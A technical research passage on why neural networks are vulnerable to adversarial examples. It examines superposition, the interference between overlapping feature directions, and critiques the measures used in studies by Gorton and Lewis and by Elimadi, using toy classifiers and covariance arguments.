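*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already found that small networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks when they represent more features per dimension. The paper is cautious about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They measured superposition by the sum of squared weights per hidden unit, which roughly equals the number of features per dimension because a represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1. Sparser features led to more superposition and, in general, greater vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both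 superposition and vulnerability, but the networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a representation from a small number of active features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the representations of more robust ResNets more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition. But representations with most of their variance in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, so reconstruction accuracy cannot distinguish less overlap between features from collapse in the total covariance.

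They also found that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last block from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect this if PGD exploited many overlaps at once. It could also happen because the attacked representations differ from those the autoencoder was trained on, so it needs more features to describe them.

Elimadi wanted to explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. Under adversarial training, Elimadi's toy network dropped its planted weak features, where a feature counts as dropped if its weight vector is shorter than 0.01. With standard training on the two sparsest datasets, the network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training removed features that the network had room to represent.

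Elimadi measures interference by scaling the weight vectors to length 1 and adding up each feature's dot products with all the others. The totals were positive for dropped features and negative for kept ones. The printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units, but the text implies a comparison of the 100 features, which requires WᵀW.

The measure has other problems, even with the right matrix. A dropped feature's weight vector is almost zero, so scaling it to length 1 gives full weight to a direction that the network barely uses. Totals near −1 can also come from arrangements other than opposite pairs. Three features at 120 degrees each have a total of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and ten classes under neural collapse also have totals of −1. The kept features had totals near −1 in an experiment without planted strengths, and Elimadi reads such totals as a sign of opposite pairs.

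Elimadi proposes that non-robust features raise the adversarial loss in two ways: attacks easily alter them, and they interfere with other features. He calls this argument conceptual rather than a formal derivation. The experiment does not separate these effects from a simpler one, which is that dropping a weak feature adds little error. Ignoring a feature with a maximum value of 0.2 adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong feature. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is small enough for the attack to overwhelm, not that it predicts a class and can be reversed.

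### Merged features and collapsed directions

The replication of the toy classifier also found that features that occur together can end up sharing a direction. Paired features stayed nearly perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, but when dimensions were scarce, their directions moved closer together as the pairing became stronger, until the classes shared roughly three directions.

Merging two feature directions differs from losing variance along a direction. Suppose two features have variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. If their directions are perpendicular, the total covariance of the representation has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If they merge onto one direction, the eigenvalues become 3.8 and 0. The shared direction gains variance, but the representation loses the difference between the features.

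In superposition, other features can add variance along the empty direction. If three such pairs merge onto three directions 120 degrees apart, and the pairs are independent of each other, the variance is 5.7 in every direction of the plane. Six features then share three directions, but no direction has collapsed. Conversely, a feature that becomes rare or weak can lose nearly all its variance while its direction stays perpendicular to the others.

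Nearly merged features are especially vulnerable to interference. Suppose two class directions are 10 degrees apart, and a third feature lies along the difference between them. Raising the first class's feature by 1 increases that class's lead over the second by only 0.015, while changing the third feature by 1 changes the lead by 0.174, more than eleven times as much. The third feature can give the difference direction high variance, so the vulnerability can occur even when that direction has not collapsed.

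The eigenvalues of the total covariance do not determine how an attack from one class to another affects a third. In two example networks from Stevinson and colleagues, the first two classes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third class has direction (1, 1)/√2 in one network and (1, −1)/√2 in the other. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged in the first network but changes it strongly in the second. Yet if the features are independent with a variance of 1, the total covariance has eigenvalues of 2 and 1 in both networks.

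### Interference or predictive features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a perturbation changes patterns that predict the class of ordinary images. Under the superposition account, it can also change unrelated patterns whose directions overlap with those of the class. Gorton and Lewis argue that this account also explains the relabelling experiments, because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features.

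The four-class example shows how this could work. A perturbation towards class 2 raises x₂, which is real evidence for that class, and also changes the other values. Its average over the three possible original classes is proportional to (0, 1, 0, −1). If a new network scored each class by how closely an input matches that class's average perturbation, it would correctly classify any ordinary input with a single active feature.

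The result changes if we remove each perturbation's changes to the original and target classes' own values, leaving only the interference. The average for class 2 is then proportional to (1, 0, 1, −2). An ordinary input with only x₂ active would score 0 for class 2 but 1 for each of classes 1 and 3, so the new network would misclassify it. Relabelling with the full perturbation and with each part separately could therefore show whether the predictive signal comes from real class evidence or from interference. The toy classifier suits this test because we know the role of every input value. For photographs, we would first need a reliable way to separate the two parts.

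Transfer between networks is less useful for telling the accounts apart, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same predictive features, the same overlaps or both. Nakkiran's perturbations, which did not transfer, could exploit overlaps specific to one network, but they could equally exploit some other flaw.

A more direct test changes the overlaps while keeping the data and the attack budget fixed. If vulnerability came only from the data's non-robust features, it should not depend on how a network arranges them, as long as the network keeps using the same ones. In the toy classifier, adding dimensions removed the successful attacks, so interference can cause errors without non-robust features. In the Gaussian problem, the two features had separate directions and did not interfere, but the classifier was still vulnerable because it gave a large weight to x₂.

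They may also occur together. Dense, weak features like those planted by Li and Li can help predict the class while adding to the overlap between features. If adversarial training drops them, superposition falls, but the network may become more robust only because it no longer relies on easily altered features. To separate these effects, researchers could narrow the layers of an adversarially trained network until its remaining features overlap as much as features did before adversarial training, while checking that it still uses the same features and has similar clean accuracy. If the network stayed robust, dropping the weak features would be the main reason for its robustness. If it became vulnerable again, the reduction in overlap would matter too.
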